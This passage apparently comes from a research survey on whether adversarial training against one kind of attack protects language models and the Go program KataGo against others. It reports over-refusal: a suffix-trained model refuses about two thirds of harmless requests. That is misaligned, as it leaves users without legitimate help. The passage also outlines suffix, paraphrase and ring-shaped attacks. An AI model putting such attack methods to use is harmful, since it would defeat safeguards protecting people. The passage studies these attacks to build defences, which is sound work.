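*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested how adversarial training transfers in language models, using attacks that add a short string to a text. The models were turned into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, so an attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The adversarially trained models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights.

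In each round of training, the researchers used gradients to find harmful strings for 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on a mixture of pooled and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%.

This protection carried over well, at every model size, to an attack that finds its strings in a different way. That was an easy test, because the other attack is weaker and also puts its string at the end of the text. Training on random strings helped much less against the gradient-based attack. That attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models benefited less.

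Howe and colleagues then kept the gradient-based attack and changed only the position of the string. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model of any size had reliable protection, though they ran this test only once per model because it took so much compute. Moving the string is a small change for an attacker, much like rotating an image instead of adding noise.

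### Training on suffixes or on paraphrases

*MixAT* (2025) compares defences against several kinds of jailbreak. A suffix attack adds an optimised string to a harmful request, and a paraphrase attack rewords the request to make it more persuasive. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which each attack obtained a harmful answer from Zephyr-7B, an open language model. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of the tested attacks succeeded, so it is analogous to 100% minus union accuracy. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

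| Training | Paraphrase | Suffix | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Suffixes | 65.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embedding changes | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Targeted latent training | 30.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Paraphrases with embedding changes | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

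Training on suffixes stopped every suffix attack but left paraphrases effective on 65% of requests. Training on paraphrases did the reverse. In both cases, some attack still worked on 77.5% of requests. Protection transferred better between similar attacks. The paraphrase-trained model resisted two methods that rewrite a request repeatedly, which succeeded on 5% and 15% of requests, compared with 85% and 97.5% against the undefended model.

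The suffix-trained model refused about two thirds of the harmless requests, so part of its apparent robustness is over-refusal, similar to excessive invariance in image classifiers. The model also came from an outside group that used its own training recipe, so the comparison with paraphrase training is not perfectly controlled.

The last row is *MixAT*'s own method, which perturbs the embeddings of both plain and paraphrased requests. It lowered the success rate of suffix attacks to 12.5% without training on suffixes, but training on embedding changes alone did equally well against suffixes. As in joint training on images, much of the gain came from combining the strengths of two kinds of training. The test used only 40 requests, so each one changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The method's "any attack" figure is 15.0% in the paper's table but 12.5% in its text.

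Latent training did not solve the problem here. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the targeted variant, which aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. At least one attack succeeded on about half the requests against the version in the table, and on 97.5% against another version. Tuning may be partly responsible. On Llama3-8B, a publicly released latent-trained model had an "any attack" rate of 40.0%, but retraining with the public code gave 67.5%.

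*CHASE* (2026) isolates the choice of training attacks more cleanly. Its defender normally trains on prompts from an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. A control run kept the base model, settings and tests the same but used prompts from a single existing attack method. The resulting defender did well against that method and much worse against others. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the usual training.

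One recent result, however, suggests that some defences can depend much less on the form of the attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the parts that control which earlier words influence the next one. After training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included human-written jailbreaks and suffixes. This method is not adversarial training, and an average can hide a weakness to one attack.

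### When training on one failure makes another worse

Training on strong elastic warps made image classifiers less robust to other attacks, and something similar can happen in language models. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma-3-27B to respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a clean one. This method also differs from adversarial training because it doesn't search for the most harmful prompt.

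Training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion, to 0.42 on a scale where the untrained model scores 1. But on the main jailbreak test, it did not reduce the success rate, which went from 49% to 51%. Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection by the user greatly reduced displays of frustration but raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%.

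Gautam and colleagues suggest that the calmer model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. If they are right, protection against one failure transfers to another that needs the same correction, but can worsen one that needs the opposite correction. They tested this transfer on only one model.

### New attacks on hardened Go programs

An attack's success is easy to define in Go because the attacker either wins or loses the game. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, although the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, and the adversary exploits this. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined whether training could remove the weakness.

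KataGo's developer had already added positions from this attack to the program's training, and the retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it. One used a different strategy and won 91% of games, and training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. Another used a variant of the ring attack and won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move.

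They next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained adversary, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the training did make attacks harder.

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack. They are more like adversarial images of a known kind, found by a more thorough search, than like an unforeseen perturbation type, although Go has no perturbation set that would settle the question. The result is in one way more discouraging than poor transfer between types, because the program didn't learn a general defence even against the attack used in its training, although people learn one easily.

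Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable case for robustness because KataGo is superhuman, the legal moves are limited, and playing robustly need not conflict with playing well. They conclude that robustness in open-ended applications "will likely be even more challenging". That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and the researchers suspect that this narrow experience contributed to the weakness. Switching the network to a vision transformer did not remove the weakness.

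### How closely do language models resemble image classifiers?

Most of the image networks in the transfer experiments were small and trained from scratch, whereas language models are trained on a vast range of text before adversarial training begins. This broad pretraining could make transfer more likely, because a model that already represents the meaning of a request can rely less on the surface form of one attack. In image models, pretraining has often accompanied better resistance to unseen perturbations. But pretraining could also make transfer less likely. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model and that a new attack may still reach.

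Howe and colleagues' results show some benefit from size. They don't show a benefit from pretraining itself, because all the Pythia models were pretrained on the same text. In *MixAT*, size did not give general protection, since Qwen2.5-32B gave harmful answers to 70% of suffix attacks before paraphrase training and 80% after it.

The open-ended output of a language model also has opposing effects on how well protection transfers to new attacks. It should help because the model can respond to every jailbreak with a refusal, whereas an image classifier must find the right label among as many as 1,000, whatever the attack. This fits the account of Gautam and colleagues. But a harmful answer can take countless forms, and training against some of them may miss the rest. Howe and colleagues tested transfer only on classifiers, so their results don't show how much open-ended output matters.

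Researchers have no agreed measure of the size of an attack on text, so they can't easily tell a stronger attack from a different kind of attack. This makes it harder to measure whether robustness transfers from one kind of attack to another. Transfer is also probably less likely for text, because a paraphrase can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, which gives the attacker more freedom than a limit on pixel changes does.

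For suffixes, length is a partial substitute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five language models on suffixes of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). This lowered the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. For a simplified transformer, they also proved an error bound that grows with

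$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where each M is the number of altered examples in the prompt, their stand-in for suffix length. Making the test attack six times longer multiplies this ratio by only about 2.4. The finding resembles robustness to a larger budget of the same perturbation type, and a suffix's length is no guide to how well the model will resist a paraphrase.
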